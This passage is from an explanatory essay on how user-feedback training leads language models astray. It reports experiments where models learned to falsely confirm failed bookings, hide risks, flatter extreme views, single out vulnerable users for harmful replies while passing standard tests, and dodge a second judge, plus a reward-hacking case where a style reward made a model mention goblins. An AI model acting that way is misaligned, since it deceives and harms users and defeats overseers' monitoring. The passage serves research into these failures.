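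- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Some users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the dangers, because simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards.
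- On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held, however extreme.

The starting model almost never behaved this way, except in some conversations about risky choices. Training probably worked quickly because the selection was relative. Every batch has a top sixteenth, even if no reply in it is openly harmful, so a reply slightly more indulgent than the rest can earn a thumbs-up. The next round then starts from a more indulgent model.

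Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when only some users reward harmful replies. In the therapy conversations, they reduced this group to 2 per cent of users, and the profiles of these users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in them while still giving the others sensible advice. A tester who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none from the vulnerable group. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the starting model.

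The model also learned to single out users whose profiles described no weakness. In another experiment, half the users rewarded harmful replies, and their profiles differed from the others' only in saying that they liked red instead of blue. The model learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use descriptions of gullibility. When the two groups began with identical messages, the model had to tell them apart from the conversation itself. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with the users who rewarded harm and in 20 per cent of conversations with the others.

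The study shows that these behaviours can arise from approval, but it doesn't estimate how common they would be in a real product. Real booking tools don't always fail, and real users may not rate conversations as language models do. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the setup are unrealistic. They argue that this matters less given the 2 per cent result, because only a small minority of real users would have to give such feedback.

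### Behaviours that verdicts can't tell apart

Suppose a model could learn either of two rules: agree with users who are right (A), or agree with all users (B). If the user is right in every conversation that anyone judges, the two rules produce the same replies and earn the same verdicts. By Bayes' rule, each verdict v changes the odds between the rules by a factor of

P(v | A) / P(v | B).

This factor is always 1, so the odds never change, however many verdicts are collected. The verdicts may contain plenty of information about other things, such as the tone users like, but none about which of these two rules the developer wanted. The starting policy and the training method then determine which rule the model learns. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility for real preference data, where people may approve of agreement because the user is right, while the model learns a broader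 link between agreement and reward.

Verdicts can separate the two rules only if users are wrong in some of the judged conversations and judges respond differently to the two rules. Suppose the user is wrong in one conversation in 1,000, and users in those conversations approve of 51 per cent of candid replies and 50 per cent of flattering ones. Getting one bit of evidence about which kind users prefer would then take about 3,500 verdicts on such conversations, or about 3.5 million verdicts in all.

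ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so a product of that size might well collect millions of verdicts. The counting bound limits how finely feedback can specify a target, but more verdicts only specify more finely what users approve of, which may not be what the developer intended. If users slightly preferred flattery, for example, millions of verdicts would reveal that preference just as clearly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) assumes a reward model trained on unlimited data. Its analysis suggests that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences rather than an error in the reward model, in which case collecting more of the same preferences wouldn't remove it.

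Sometimes the judge can't tell a good response from a bad one. In the booking experiment, a false confirmation would look the same to the user as a true one. Williams and colleagues added a second judge, a language model that could see the booking had failed, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the second judge often missed.

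Developers can also choose cases that make an unwanted shortcut less useful, but only if they have thought of that shortcut. Nie and colleagues removed pairs of responses that differed too much in length or number of emojis, to make their reward model less likely to base its scores on those features.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an unintended habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. This reward judged style and didn't come from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that the company checked, it tended to give higher scores to answers containing those words. OpenAI applied it only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, so a model that also mentioned goblins without those instructions would have earned the same reward as one that didn't.

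During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the nerdy instructions. Later training on the model's own outputs may have spread the behaviour further. In March 2026, OpenAI dropped the personality, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, and it had to add an instruction to its coding tool to stop the model from mentioning goblins.
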